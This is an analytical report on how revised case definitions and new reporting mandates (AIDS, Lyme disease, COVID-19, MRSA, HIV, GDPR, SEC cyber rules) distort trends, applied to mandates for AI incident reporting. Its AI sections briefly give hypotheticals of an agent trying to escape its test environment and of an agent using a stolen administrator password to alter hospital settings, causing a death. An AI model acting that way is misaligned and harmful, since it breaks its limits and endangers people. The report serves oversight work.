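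There was also an error in the other direction. Health departments followed up some people whom clinics had first reported under the new criteria, and may have found listed illnesses that would otherwise have gone unreported. Nobody could say how far the two errors cancelled out. The first error probably grew with time, as more patients were added to the series because of a blood count before they fell ill.

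### How CDC estimated the old series

CDC's solution was to estimate when the people reported on a blood count alone would have become cases under the old definition. CDC did this in four steps:

1. It took the patients whose reports did include an AIDS-defining illness, sorted them by date of diagnosis and allowed for reports that had yet to arrive.
2. For everyone else, it used data from a separate study of people with HIV, the Adult/Adolescent Spectrum of Disease Project, to estimate how long people with a given CD4 count took to develop their first such illness. The median was 19 months.
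3. It spread these patients over the months after their blood tests according to those probabilities. Suppose that 1,000 people had a count of about 50 in January and that 4% of such people fall ill in the sixth month. The method then adds 40 illnesses to July's total, and other numbers to the months before and after.
4. It added the observed and the expected illnesses together for each period.

The estimate came to about 60,000 illnesses in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3%, while reports rose by 111%. Both estimates are well above the 49,016 cases reported in 1992 because they go by date of diagnosis, allow for late reports and include expected illnesses that nobody had reported.

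The adjustment also changed which groups seemed to account for the epidemic's growth. Raw reports rose by 136% among women and heterosexual men who injected drugs, slightly more than the 130% among people infected through heterosexual contact. In the adjusted figures, illness rose by 8% among people who injected drugs and 23% among those infected through heterosexual contact, and fell by 1% among gay and bisexual men. An official deciding where to spend prevention money would have drawn different conclusions from the two sets of figures.

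The method has known biases. Some people who were reported because of a blood count died before developing a listed illness, so the estimate includes illnesses that never happened. Others already had a listed illness that nobody reported, so the method dates that illness too late. CDC calculated that correcting for both would raise the estimates by only about 2% for 1992 and 3% for 1993.

A bigger problem was that CDC had no data on how long patients with the three newly added illnesses would take to develop one of the old ones. It included these patients in its estimates, making up 4% of the total for 1992 and 8% for 1993. Without them, the totals would be about 57,600 and 57,000, a 1% fall instead of a 3% rise. But excluding them all would produce an undercount, since some would soon have developed an illness on the old list. It seems safest to conclude that AIDS as previously defined stayed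 roughly level between the two years rather than doubling.

### Adding near misses to an AI mandate

GovAI's proposal to make developers report near misses resembles the 1993 revision of the AIDS case definition, because in both cases the authority starts counting something that can come before harm. Some of the same effects are likely. Developers will have old near misses in their logs, so reports will probably be highest in the first months. Reports will probably also rise most for the developers that monitor their agents most closely, whether or not those agents behave any worse, just as reported AIDS cases rose most among people with haemophilia.

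A very low CD4 count usually led to illness, but most near misses presumably lead to nothing. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, for example, that attempt would never have been counted later under the old definition. Adding near misses should therefore raise the count permanently, whereas Karon and colleagues expected the AIDS count to settle near its old level.

The second difference is that CDC could estimate illnesses from blood counts because it knew roughly how long the illnesses took to follow. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI incidents, and any estimate would soon be out of date as models and safeguards changed. A regulator can't count on reconstructing the old series afterwards, so it needs to keep that series going from the first day.

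That takes more than a separate column for actual harm. Suppose a developer finds in March that an agent has obtained an administrator's password and files a near-miss report. In June it learns that the agent had used the password to change a hospital's settings and that a patient died as a result. If nobody amends the March report, the death will be missing from the harm series, just as the November pneumonia was missing from the old AIDS series. Since California leaves amendments optional, Cal OES could reduce the problem by requesting an update on every near miss after, say, six months, and asking specifically whether the event now fits any of the original four categories.

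### Lyme disease in 2022: less evidence, in some places

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks. It often begins with a spreading rash, and laboratories diagnose it mainly by looking for antibodies in the blood. Until 2022, health departments usually needed information about the patient's symptoms as well as a positive test before counting a case.

As infections increased, this became too much work for several of the worst-affected states, and some adopted their own methods. New York, for example, investigated only a sample of its cases, according to *Lyme Carditis Identified by a Novel Syndromic Surveillance Definition* (2026). These methods often kept cases out of the national count.

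From 1 January 2022, a positive laboratory result was enough to count someone as a Lyme disease case in "high-incidence" jurisdictions (at least 10 confirmed cases per 100,000 people over three years). Fifteen states and the District of Columbia qualified. *Surveillance for Lyme Disease After Implementation of a Revised Case Definition* (Kugeler, Earley and colleagues, 2024) compared the first year of the new rule with the average for 2017 to 2019, leaving out 2020 and 2021, which the pandemic had disrupted.

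| | Yearly average, 2017–2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37,118 | 62,551 | +68.5% |
| Massachusetts | 144 | 5,052 | +3,408% |
| New York | 4,345 | 16,798 | +287% |
| Connecticut | 1,714 | 2,022 | +18% |
| Pennsylvania | 10,369 | 8,413 | −19% |
| New Hampshire | 1,506 | 1,085 | −28% |
| All low-incidence states | 2,561 | 2,817 | +10% |

Massachusetts and New York produced about two-thirds of the 68.5% national increase in reports. In the rest of the country, reports rose by 25%. The increase was particularly large in states that had previously cut back their investigations, so the national figure depended heavily on how two health departments had been handling their workload before 2022.

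The old figures had also made neighbouring states look implausibly different. Massachusetts recorded 2.1 cases per 100,000 people a year and New Hampshire recorded 109.4. In 2022, under the revised definition, the figures were 71.9 and 78.8. The revision made the high-incidence states much easier to compare with one another, but it also made 2022 hard to compare with earlier years.

Some counts fell even though the new rule was easier to meet. Real changes in infection may have contributed, but the rule also leaves out some patients. In the first weeks of infection, a patient can have the typical rash before a test can detect antibodies. Under earlier definitions, such a patient could be counted on the basis of a doctor's report. High-incidence states now rely on laboratory results, so those whose doctors used to report many rashes may have lost cases. Because the new definition added some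 patients and removed others, the net change in a state's total doesn't show how many were added or removed.

### Who was counted, and when they fell ill

The revision shifted recorded Lyme disease cases toward older patients. The recorded rate rose by 11.5% among children aged 5 to 9 and by about 120% among adults aged 75 to 79. A doctor who didn't know about the new rule could easily have concluded that the disease was spreading among the elderly.

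Kugeler and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Doctors may order more blood tests for older patients. Their illness may also more often have spread through the body by the time of diagnosis. And older people may be more likely to have antibodies from an earlier infection, since these can persist for months or years after treatment. Under the new rule, an 80-year-old with an unrelated fever counts as a case if the test picks up an old infection. The old rule excluded some of these false cases by requiring symptoms.

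Most records also stopped including the event date. Health departments had recorded when the illness began for 67.8% of cases in 2017 to 2019, but for only 4.8% in 2022, because nobody had to contact the doctor any more. The remaining dates, those of diagnosis, testing and reporting, peaked two weeks later in the summer than illness onset had. Kugeler and colleagues attribute the shift to the time the body takes to produce detectable antibodies. Combining the old onset dates with the new test dates in one series would therefore make the Lyme season appear to have moved two weeks later.

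CDC's text of the 2022 definition also changed the labels: high-incidence jurisdictions have no "confirmed" category, and a case there with strong laboratory evidence is "probable". These jurisdictions report about 95% of the country's cases. An analyst who had always used confirmed cases, because they seemed the most reliable, would have seen the national count fall to almost nothing.

### A stricter rule elsewhere

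Low-incidence states still have to collect clinical information, and their case definition became stricter because a probable case now requires objective signs of infection. Total cases in these states rose by 10% because of increases in Michigan and Ohio, while the total for the other states fell by about 10%. The median rate among low-incidence states fell by 24%.

The national map of Lyme disease cases therefore shows a sharper contrast between regions than before, partly because officials in different regions use different rules. In Scientific American's *Spike in Lyme Disease Cases Reflects More Accurate Surveillance*, Richard Ostfeld, an ecologist who studies tick-borne disease, said the difference in rules would tend to exaggerate growth in the north compared with the south. This matters to researchers studying whether a warming climate is changing where ticks live.

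The dividing line can also create new breaks in the trend. A state that averages 10 confirmed cases per 100,000 people over three years must switch permanently to the laboratory rule. Its count may jump in the year it switches, even if infections have been rising by only a few per cent a year.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses Lyme disease as an indicator of climate change, but changes to the case definition have broken the data series. In EPA's *Technical Documentation* (2024), three marked breaks divide the national chart into four segments, and a map of 2022 alone has replaced the map of trends by state. The agency concludes that "it is not possible to control for the case definition changes."

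CDC could adjust AIDS counts for the revised definition because an outside study connected the added criterion to the old ones. It could not do the same for Lyme disease because the revision ended the collection of information needed to apply the old definition in high-incidence states. A positive test from Massachusetts in 2022 usually comes with no record of symptoms, so nobody can tell from it whether the patient would have counted as a case in 2019.

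The old baseline can still mislead people. According to CDC's *Lyme Disease Surveillance and Data*, updated in September 2026, states now report more than 80,000 cases a year. That is more than double the average for 2017 to 2019, but about 28% more than in 2022, the first year under the present definition.

The revision was still defensible, because health departments had been spending scarce staff time on a rule that several of them could not follow. Elizabeth Schiffman, an epidemiologist at Minnesota's health department, told Scientific American that a system might not need to count every case if it could show where and how things were changing. Counts under the new rule may show those changes well from 2022 onwards.

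### Accepting an automated alert as evidence

AI regulators could face the same workload problem. A large developer may run many millions of agent sessions and use software to flag suspicious behaviour, but its engineers can't investigate every flag. If a mandate counts only incidents that a person has investigated and confirmed, the count will partly depend on how many investigators each company employs. A regulator might reasonably accept certain automated alerts as sufficient evidence, much as health officials accepted laboratory results.

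The Lyme figures suggest that the largest rises would probably come from the companies that had investigated the smallest share of their alerts. A company could go from reporting almost no incidents to reporting thousands, as Massachusetts did with Lyme cases. Some alerts would be false, and others would be repeats of a known fault. Products with thorough logging would seem to have become more dangerous than products with little logging, as Lyme disease seemed to have shifted towards the age groups that doctors test most.

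An alert-based count would also miss incidents that monitoring software detects poorly, just as the laboratory rule can miss a patient with a rash but no antibodies. If an agent gives a customer plausible but harmful advice, for example, the customer may notice before any monitor does. Regulators would do better to accept both alerts and reports from people, and to record which kind of evidence supports each incident.

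Some of the damage is easier to avoid with software than with disease, because logs normally record when an agent took each action, while a blood test can't show when a person fell ill. The reporting form only needs a field for the time of the first harmful action as well as one for the time of the alert. Without the first field, many companies would probably submit the alert time because their systems produce it automatically.

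Regulators could also investigate a sample, as New York did earlier. Suppose a developer has 2,000 alerts in a year and investigators examine 200 at random. If 30 prove to be incidents under the old, stricter rule, the old series can continue with an estimate of 300. Because of sampling error, the true figure could be between about 200 and 400. That is too imprecise to detect a change of 10%, but it would help keep readers from mistaking 2,000 alerts for a sudden wave of incidents.

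Lyme tests were also changing when the rule changed in 2022. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared a new type of test in 2019 that was better at detecting early infections, which could have raised the count. Some health departments also had trouble recognising the new results in their computer systems, which could have lowered it. AI developers replace their monitoring software much more often than laboratories replace their tests. If a regulator begins to accept alerts in the same quarter that several developers install a better monitor, it won't be able to separate the two effects. Asking developers to state which version of a monitor raised each alert would at least show when the monitor had changed.

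### Different thresholds in different jurisdictions

The problem Ostfeld describes could already distort comparisons between jurisdictions. Counts in the EU and Illinois could grow faster than California's, even when the same companies report, because the EU has a lower computing threshold and Illinois has an earlier reporting deadline.

A mandate could also create such a difference within one jurisdiction. To keep the workload manageable, a regulator might let the largest developers file alerts without investigating them, while smaller companies still had to establish what happened. The largest companies would then look worse partly because they faced the easier rule. A growing company that moved into the largest group would show a jump in reported incidents that year, like a state that crosses the Lyme threshold.

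Harmonising the rules would involve the trade-off seen in Massachusetts and New Hampshire. If the three American states agreed on one definition, each would probably break its own series to make the three comparable. As with widening California's definition, this would disrupt the least trend data while the series are short.

### COVID-19 in early 2020: repeated revisions during real growth

The AIDS and Lyme revisions each took effect on a single date, while the underlying number of cases was changing slowly. China's COVID-19 counts were harder to interpret because the case definition changed every week or two while infections were multiplying.

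*Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, *The Lancet Public Health*, 2020) examined seven versions of the COVID-19 case definition that China's National Health Commission issued between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The first was extremely narrow. A patient needed a link to Wuhan or one of its wet markets, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia (including a failure to improve on antibiotics) and a virus sample whose full genome closely matched the new coronavirus.

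Later versions relaxed these conditions as doctors learned about the disease. The second dropped the antibiotic requirement and accepted a PCR test, which is much quicker than sequencing a genome. The third changed only how doctors graded severity. The fourth accepted links to other places with cases and required fewer clinical signs. The fifth allowed doctors in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, to diagnose the disease from symptoms and a chest scan without a test for the virus. The sixth withdrew that option after the supply of tests improved, and the seventh added antibody tests.

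Tsang and colleagues estimated how much each change increased the share of infections that became confirmed cases:

| Change of version | Estimated increase in the share detected | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 7.1 times | 4.8 to 10.9 |
| Second to fourth | 2.8 times | 1.9 to 4.2 |
| Fourth to fifth | 4.2 times | 2.6 to 7.3 |

Multiplied together, the central estimates imply that the fifth version detected more than 80 times as large a share of infections as the first.

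### How the model separates growth from redefinition

The method distinguishes epidemic growth from a wider case definition by their different effects on a logarithmic chart. An early epidemic tends to grow by a constant percentage each day, which gives a straight line. A wider definition multiplies the count once, which raises the line without making it steeper. Tsang and colleagues fitted such lines to cases sorted by the date symptoms began, with an upward step for each new version of the definition. They allowed the slope to change after 23 January, when the authorities locked down Wuhan and other cities.

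Someone who fell ill a few days before a revision might not see a doctor until after it, and would then be counted under the new definition. The model therefore allowed each revision to affect people whose symptoms had begun up to 10 days before it.

If an analyst ignores the jumps in a count caused by broader case definitions, the fitted trend will be too steep. Suppose infections grow by 8% a day, doubling about every nine days. Over 12 days they will multiply by about 2.5. If a new definition also makes the count 2.8 times as large over the same 12 days, reported cases will multiply by about 7, and the epidemic will seem to double roughly every four days.

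The estimates for the period before 23 January show an error of about this size:

| Doubling time in days | Wuhan | Rest of Hubei | Rest of mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the revisions | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Adjusting for them | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The error also raises the estimate of how many people each patient infected. Under the study's main assumptions, that estimate was 2.8 to 3.5 without the adjustment and 1.8 to 2.0 with it. The epidemic was growing quickly in either case, but a government planning hospital beds would need twice as many in four days under the unadjusted estimate and in eight days under the adjusted one.

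The adjusted curve is higher and flatter than the reported one. Tsang and colleagues estimated that China would have confirmed 232,000 cases by 20 February, rather than 55,508, if it had used the fifth version throughout and had enough tests. Most of the missing cases came early. They estimated that Wuhan had about 11,000 symptomatic infections by 1 January, compared with 114 in the official data. The adjusted curve starts from a much larger base, so it climbs less steeply.

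### The spike of 12 February

The reported curve was most misleading in mid-February. The Commission released the fifth version of the case definition on 4 February, but Hubei began to apply it only on 12 February, according to *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*. Officials reported 19,198 cases on 12 and 13 February. *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* treats this figure as an outlier caused by the new criteria. In the model by Tsang and colleagues, new illnesses in Wuhan were already falling by about 15% a day when reported cases jumped.

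The social media study adjusted its data only for this February change. Its researchers judged the other revisions relatively minor, partly because the daily counts showed no abrupt jumps when those versions came out. Tsang and colleagues, however, found the largest effect in January. Both observations can be correct, because a sevenfold increase is hard to see when the numbers are small, delays spread it over many days and the count is already climbing. The lack of a visible jump is therefore weak evidence that a revision did not distort the trend.

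The exact estimates warrant caution. Testing capacity was growing while the case definition was broadening, and a model that uses only case counts can't fully separate the two effects. Tsang and colleagues also assumed that each revision had the same effect everywhere, although only Hubei allowed diagnosis without a virus test. When they allowed revisions to reach back 15 days instead of 10, the estimated total rose from 232,000 to 253,000, with an interval from 158,000 to 436,000. The finding that unadjusted figures exaggerated the speed of growth is much more secure than any of the multipliers.

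### Repeated revisions of an AI definition

An AI incident definition could easily follow the Chinese pattern. Regulators start with a narrow list of harms, learn from real incidents what it leaves out, and add to it while the use of AI is growing. Each revision raises the count, so the errors accumulate. Suppose incidents really increase by 50% a year for two years, and the regulator widens the definition once a year, doubling the count each time. After two years, incidents have multiplied by 2.25 and reports by 9. Anyone who takes the growth in reports for growth in incidents will conclude that incidents are tripling every year.

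Regulators probably couldn't correct this the way Tsang and colleagues did. They had tens of thousands of cases, dated by day, and could assume that an uncontrolled epidemic grows smoothly. California may receive only a handful of reports a year. Regulators also have no reason to expect AI incidents to follow a smooth curve, since the release of a popular new agent could double them in a month. If that release happened close to a revision, a statistical model couldn't show which of the two had raised the count.

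When the definition changes, it is better to sort the same incidents under both the old and the new versions. Dividing the new count by the old gives a comparability ratio. Regulators can make this possible by collecting enough facts about each incident to apply either definition later. Each report should also state which version the company applied, and the regulator should publish the date on which each company adopted the new one, because a developer might take months to retrain its staff and rewrite its internal procedures. Hubei's eight-day delay in applying a new definition produced a spike on a date when the national rules had not changed.

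## The first years of a reporting mandate

A launch effect is a change in the number of reported incidents caused by the start of a mandate rather than by a change in how many incidents occur. It has four main causes. The mandate covers organisations that never reported before, and it makes others aware of a duty they might have overlooked. Some organisations then build systems to find incidents, which can take years. Staff who are unsure what the rule means also report doubtful cases to be safe.

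Wider coverage, greater awareness and better detection all raise completeness. Reports of doubtful cases mostly add events that don't meet the definition. Suppose 200 qualifying events happen every year, and the firms responsible for half of them report voluntarily. If these firms find and file 40% of their events, the authority receives 40 reports. A mandate that makes the other firms report at the same rate raises the count to 80. If training and monitoring then raise the rate to 60%, the count reaches 120. Another 40 reports of doubtful cases bring it to 160, four times the original count, although the number of qualifying events hasn't changed.

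The first year's count is a poor baseline because unfinished monitoring misses some incidents, while doubtful filings and any backlog of old events reported at launch inflate the total. These errors fade at different speeds, so the count can rise or fall in the second year even if the systems are no more or less safe.

### MRSA in England: one jump, then a plateau

MRSA is a bacterium that resists several common antibiotics and can cause fatal bloodstream infections in hospital patients. English laboratories had reported these infections voluntarily for years. In April 2001 the government made reporting compulsory for all acute NHS trusts, which run general and specialist hospitals.

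England had 4,563 voluntary reports in 2001 and 7,258 mandatory ones in the year from April 2001, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. The two periods share nine months, so most of the 59% difference must come from the change of system. Someone who joined the two series would conclude that infections had risen 5.7-fold since 1996, when laboratories sent in 1,273 reports. The voluntary reports alone rose 3.6-fold, but according to the Health Protection Agency's *Surveillance of Healthcare Associated Infections Report* (2008), the rise before 2001 probably reflected better reporting as well as more infections.

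A correction factor calculated from the years in which a voluntary and a mandatory system both ran applies only to those years. The Health Protection Agency found that about 70% of the infections in the mandatory system each year from 2002 to 2006 also appeared in the voluntary one. Dividing older voluntary counts by 0.7 would be unreliable, because more laboratories had been joining the voluntary scheme since 1990 and it probably captured a smaller share in 1996. The schemes also differed in what they counted, since laboratories could leave a positive blood test out of their voluntary reports if they thought it clinically unimportant. Volunteers are often enthusiasts, as the agency points out, so a voluntary count can leave out the hospitals with the worst records.

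Joining California's figures to a press-based collection such as the AI Incident Database would create the same problem, though the error would probably be in the opposite direction. The database includes many harms far below California's thresholds, so the joined series would appear to show a sharp fall in AI incidents in 2026.

Yvette Cooper, then a health minister, warned Parliament in May 2002 that the first mandatory MRSA data "can be used as baselines only and do not indicate trends" (Hansard, 2002). The first year turned out to be quite a good baseline for MRSA. The table compares MRSA with two other infections that English hospitals had to start reporting soon afterwards.

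| Reports in England | First year | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA in the blood, from April 2001 | 7,249 | 7,330 | 7,684 | 7,212 |
| *C. difficile*, age 65 and over, from January 2004 | 44,563 | about 51,700 | 55,635 | about 50,600 |
| Resistant enterococci in the blood, from October 2003 | 628 | 757 | 903 | 910 |

The MRSA figures come from *Surveillance and epidemiology of MRSA bacteraemia in the UK* (Johnson, Pearson and Duckworth, 2005), except for the second year's figure, which comes from Hansard (2004). The count stayed within about 6% of its starting level for four years, most likely because hospital laboratories were already routinely testing blood samples for MRSA. The mandate had much more effect on who reported results than on who tested for the infection.

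A legal duty to report still did not produce a complete count. Scotland launched its own mandatory scheme in April 2001. In January 2003, officials began adding cases from the national reference laboratory to those hospitals had reported. Johnson and colleagues describe a rise of about 15% in the recorded rate, although the added cases had always been reportable.

The government later used the third year, 2003–04, as the baseline for a target of halving MRSA infections. By early 2008 the quarterly count had fallen 57%, from a baseline of 1,925 to 836, according to the National Audit Office's *Trends in rates of Healthcare Associated Infection in England 2004 to 2008* (2009). Measured against the first year, the fall would have been about 54%, so the choice of baseline year made little difference to the result.

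### *C. difficile*: a slower climb

The choice mattered much more for *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, mostly in older patients who have taken antibiotics. The Health Protection Agency estimated that completeness improved by roughly 24% to 33% when reporting became compulsory for patients aged 65 and over. But the count then rose another 25% in two years.

The 2007 count was about 14% higher than the 2004 count but 9% lower than the 2006 count, so a minister could have used it as evidence of either failure or success.

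Much of the early rise probably came from laboratories changing how they tested. Before the mandate, laboratories reported cases without defined clinical criteria, according to the National Audit Office report. Afterwards, a case meant a positive test on a liquid stool sample, and officials advised laboratories to test every such sample. Two years later, a survey found 21% of laboratories still weren't testing all liquid samples, and a quarter weren't testing samples from outside hospitals. A more dangerous strain was also spreading at the time, so some of the increase may have been real.

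In October 2007 the government set a target of cutting *C. difficile* cases by 30% from their 2007–08 level, according to the National Audit Office (2009). For older patients, this baseline came after the first years of reporting. But for patients aged 2 to 64, who made up 18% of cases, it was the first year of mandatory reporting, which began in April 2007. Officials also changed the rule for combining repeat tests on one patient in January 2008, before the baseline year had ended.

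Reports of bloodstream infections with enterococci resistant to glycopeptides, a class of antibiotics, followed a similar path. They rose 44% by the third year and then levelled off. The number of trusts reporting no cases fell from 74 to 41, out of about 170. Hospitals gradually learning to report would produce these figures, but so would an infection spreading to new hospitals, and the Health Protection Agency did find localised outbreaks.

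AI developers probably resemble the laboratories that reported *C. difficile* more than those that reported MRSA. A company that already reviews its agents' activity could report fairly completely from the first month. Other companies will have to decide what to log, build monitors and train people to read the alerts, so their counts could climb for years.

### HIV: states that joined late

In the United States, state law determines how clinics report HIV infections. Some states collected patients' names from early on, while others used codes, which made it harder to combine their data. CDC advised all states to use names in 1999 and strengthened this to a recommendation in 2005. California switched to names in April 2006, and Vermont was the last state to switch, in April 2008.

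CDC left a state out of its HIV trend data until the state had reported cases by name for at least four years, so that data collection could settle and analysts could adjust the figures. The report for 2006 therefore used data from 33 states.

New York began reporting HIV cases by name in June 2000, but CDC first included the state in a national analysis in 2005. Its inclusion added 36,111 diagnoses, according to Espinoza, Hall and colleagues. New York accounted for about 20% of the new diagnoses in that analysis, which made the total about a quarter larger than it would have been without the state. The Los Angeles Times' *New HIV Infections Decline for Blacks, Increase for Gays* reported a CDC official's warning that the report was not comparable with earlier ones.

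The trend remained comparable because CDC also added New York's data to the earlier years. In the same 33 states, diagnoses fell 6%, from 41,207 in 2001 to 38,685 in 2004. Comparing the new report's total with the previous report's would probably have shown a large rise.

CDC also published totals that included the newest states. Robert Janssen, who directed its HIV division, said the higher number for 2006 came from adding states such as California and Illinois and did not show an increase in diagnoses (quoted in KFF Health News' *CDC Releases Surveillance Report on U.S. 2006 HIV/AIDS Cases*).

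Keeping the same states in the comparison did not remove every reporting effect. CDC's *HIV/AIDS Statistics and Surveillance* discusses a 15% increase in diagnoses between 2004 and 2007 in 34 states that had all met the four-year rule. CDC listed four possible reasons for the 2007 rise, starting with changes to the states' own reporting regulations.

### Data breaches under the GDPR

Companies can respond to a new reporting duty differently from hospitals, because they may fear a fine for not reporting. From 25 May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required organisations to report certain breaches of personal data within 72 hours. Organisations in the United Kingdom, then still an EU member, reported them to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

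The ICO received about 1,750 reports in June 2018, more than four times the level in March and April, according to Pinsent Masons' *ICO shares insight on data breach reporting requirements*. The count had already reached about 700 in May, although the duty applied only in the last week. Anna Flanagan, a lawyer at the firm, attributed the increase partly to organisations getting their procedures ready in advance. Reporting can therefore rise before a mandate takes effect, so the months just before it are also a poor baseline.

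The ICO received 13,840 reports under the GDPR in its reporting year, up from 3,311 in 2017–18 (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *ICO Publishes First Annual Report Since GDPR's Implementation*). It welcomed the fourfold increase as a sign that organisations were taking the law seriously, and did not treat it as evidence of a matching decline in data security.

In September 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, the ICO's deputy commissioner, said some organisations were over-reporting data breaches because they wanted to be transparent, wanted to manage a perceived risk, or thought they had to report everything. He expected this in the early months of a new system, according to Pinsent Masons' *ICO warns over reporting data breaches*.

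The ICO's breach helpline filtered out some doubtful cases before they entered the count. According to the ICO speech *CBI Cyber Security*, the line was taking about 500 calls a week, and in roughly a third of them the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach didn't need reporting. If all those callers had filed anyway, the ICO might have received another 700 or so reports a month. Opening or closing such a helpline could therefore noticeably change the number of reports a regulator receives.

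In the first nine months of the GDPR, the ICO closed 7,771 cases without further action, or 66% of the breaches reported to it, according to Pinsent Masons' *GDPR 72 hour reporting window*. A genuine breach may need no action from the regulator, so 66% is not the share of false reports. The figures imply about 1,300 reports a month in the UK, while France averaged 307, Italy 170 and Spain 94 under the same regulation. Differences in the number of breaches seem unlikely to explain why the UK had nearly 14 times as many reports as Spain. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will also send reports to national authorities, so its first country totals may reflect local guidance and legal caution more than the AI incidents themselves.

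Until December 2018, the ICO also closed fewer cases each month than it received. A similar backlog at Cal OES would move incidents from California's first annual summary into its second and make incidents appear to rise.

### Cyber incidents reported to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a narrower duty. Since 18 December 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They report it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing. Smaller companies had until 15 June 2024 to start.

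Some early filers used Item 1.05 without having concluded that the incident was material, which was safer than having to explain later why they hadn't used it. Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both did this in January 2024, after hackers broke into their email systems.

On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents. He suggested that they disclose other incidents, including those they were still assessing, under a different item, such as 8.01, which is for voluntary disclosures. Companies then began moving such disclosures to Item 8.01. Someone who counted only Item 1.05 filings could have mistaken the shift for an improvement in security.

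The guidance made the filings more useful to investors, but counts from before and after it were no longer comparable, and smaller companies became subject to the requirement less than four weeks later. An analyst can reduce the problem by counting filings under both items from the start and sorting the incidents by what each company said about materiality. An AI regulator could make this easier by having developers mark on the form whether they think the incident qualifies, are unsure, or are filing as a precaution. Later guidance might then reduce the precautionary filings without changing the count of the others.

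### Knowing who should report

The simplest protection is a register of every firm the mandate covers. English health officials knew which trusts existed, so they could see how many had reported no resistant enterococci. They could also mark a total as incomplete, as in the MRSA table in Hansard, where one region's figure is marked as covering 24 of its 25 trusts because one had sent its data late.

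Without a register of the companies that must report, an authority can't tell a company with no incidents from one that doesn't know about the law. The US order on automated vehicle crashes names the companies that must report. Outsiders often can't check which companies meet California's computing threshold, so Cal OES would have to ask them and publish how many say they do.

A register should also record mergers. When two English trusts merged, the Health Protection Agency combined their earlier figures as well, so the merged trust had a continuous history. If one AI developer buys another, the authority should combine their earlier figures too. Otherwise the buyer's incident count will jump after the purchase, making it seem more dangerous than before.

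The next step is to require nil returns, in which a firm states that it had nothing to report for a period. An English programme for monitoring strains of *C. difficile* shows why. In 2007–08 officials gave each hospital trust a week to send in samples. The Health Protection Agency received none from 65 hospitals, and only 11 of those sent a nil return. The other 54 might have had no cases that week or might have ignored the request. The agency said compliance was patchy and began to investigate.

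California has the same uncertainty about its whole mandate, as the Assembly committee chair's remark about compliance in August showed. A January summary with no incidents could mean that every developer looked and found nothing, or that nobody filed. Signed nil returns would at least rule out the second possibility.

A nil return still can't prove that nothing happened, because a developer with poor monitoring will find very little to report, even if it is honest. Developers should therefore state on the form roughly what share of agent activity they monitored. If that share rose from 20% to 80%, readers would know to expect more reports the following year.

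### Comparing the same firms

A fixed panel is a group of organisations that reported throughout the period being compared. The National Audit Office report used one for voluntary reports of bloodstream infections, because the number of reports could change sharply when a laboratory moved from manual to automatic reporting. It kept the 174 of 250 laboratories that had reported consistently in each of the previous five years. These laboratories accounted for 70% of the recorded infections.

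The panel removed the effect of laboratories joining and leaving, but not the effect of changes within them. Even in the panel, reports of one group of skin bacteria doubled between 2003 and 2007. These bacteria often contaminate blood samples, and microbiologists may have become more willing to regard them as real infections. The report described the rise as too large to be explained by changes in reporting alone and called for further investigation.

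The same calculation applies to AI developers, though the panel would be tiny. Suppose five developers file 20 reports in 2027 and 22 in 2028, and a sixth starts reporting in 2028 and files 8. Total reports rise by 50%, from 20 to 30, while the panel's reports rise by 10%. Some of the sixth developer's reports may come from its own launch effect, so its first year should stay out of the trend even though the incidents are real.

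The authority can include the newcomer in the comparison from 2030. If the newcomer files 6 reports in 2029 and the original five file 22 again, the panel shows no change for that year. If all six then file 35 reports in 2030, up from 28 in 2029, that is a rise of 25%. Multiplying the yearly changes (1.10 × 1.00 × 1.25) gives a rise of about 38% since 2027, compared with 75% for the raw total.

A panel can mislead if customers move to a developer outside it. Suppose the sixth developer takes a fifth of the business of the other five and the overall number of incidents stays the same. The panel's count falls by a fifth, and AI seems to have become safer. The authority should therefore publish the full total beside the panel figure, with a measure of use for both if it has one. The full total also covers the newcomer, which might be the least careful firm in the market.

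If only one new firm has joined, publishing both the total and the panel's count lets anyone subtract one from the other and learn how many incidents that firm reported. California's summary must be anonymised, so Cal OES might have to give ranges, ask the firm for permission, or wait until several firms have joined.

### How long to wait

A trial period gives firms time to practise before anyone treats their reports as a trend. Johnson and colleagues report that Northern Ireland piloted MRSA reporting from April 2001 and made it mandatory a year later. England had no pilot, but Hansard (2003) records that officials published results for every trust in June 2002, after the first full year of reporting.

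The English and American experience gives no standard length for the trial. MRSA counts were fairly stable from the first year, while *C. difficile* and resistant enterococci took about three years to level off. The CDC required four years for HIV.

Four years would be too long for AI, because California would have no trend data until 2030. It might be better to watch for signs that reporting has settled, such as fewer firms filing for the first time, a steady share of reports that fail the definition, and few changes in monitoring. The number of reports shouldn't be one of these signs, because it may stay level when better reporting hides a real improvement in safety.

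### Are these measures worth the trouble?

Companies could object that nil returns are needless paperwork, but the burden looks small under the American state laws. If ten developers each filed a return every quarter, a state would receive 40 short statements a year, whereas the ICO's breach line took 500 calls a week. English hospitals have accepted a heavier routine. When the Department of Health extended mandatory reporting to bloodstream infections with the non-resistant form of the MRSA bacterium, it required each trust's chief executive to sign off the figures every month.

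Most of the cost of a nil return would come from the checking behind the signature, because a careful lawyer won't let an executive sign that there were no incidents until somebody has searched for them. That search is also the main benefit, since it finds incidents that would otherwise go unreported. But adding nil returns later can cause a second launch effect, so a regulator should require them from the first day. If California adds them in 2028, its count may rise because developers have started looking harder.

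The objection is stronger in Europe. Article 73 will cover providers of high-risk systems in many industries, including small firms that sell one product. Quarterly returns from all of them would create a lot of paperwork, and authorities would struggle to chase the missing ones. Annual returns, or quarterly returns from a random sample of providers, would be more reasonable. Authorities could use either to estimate how many firms know about the duty.

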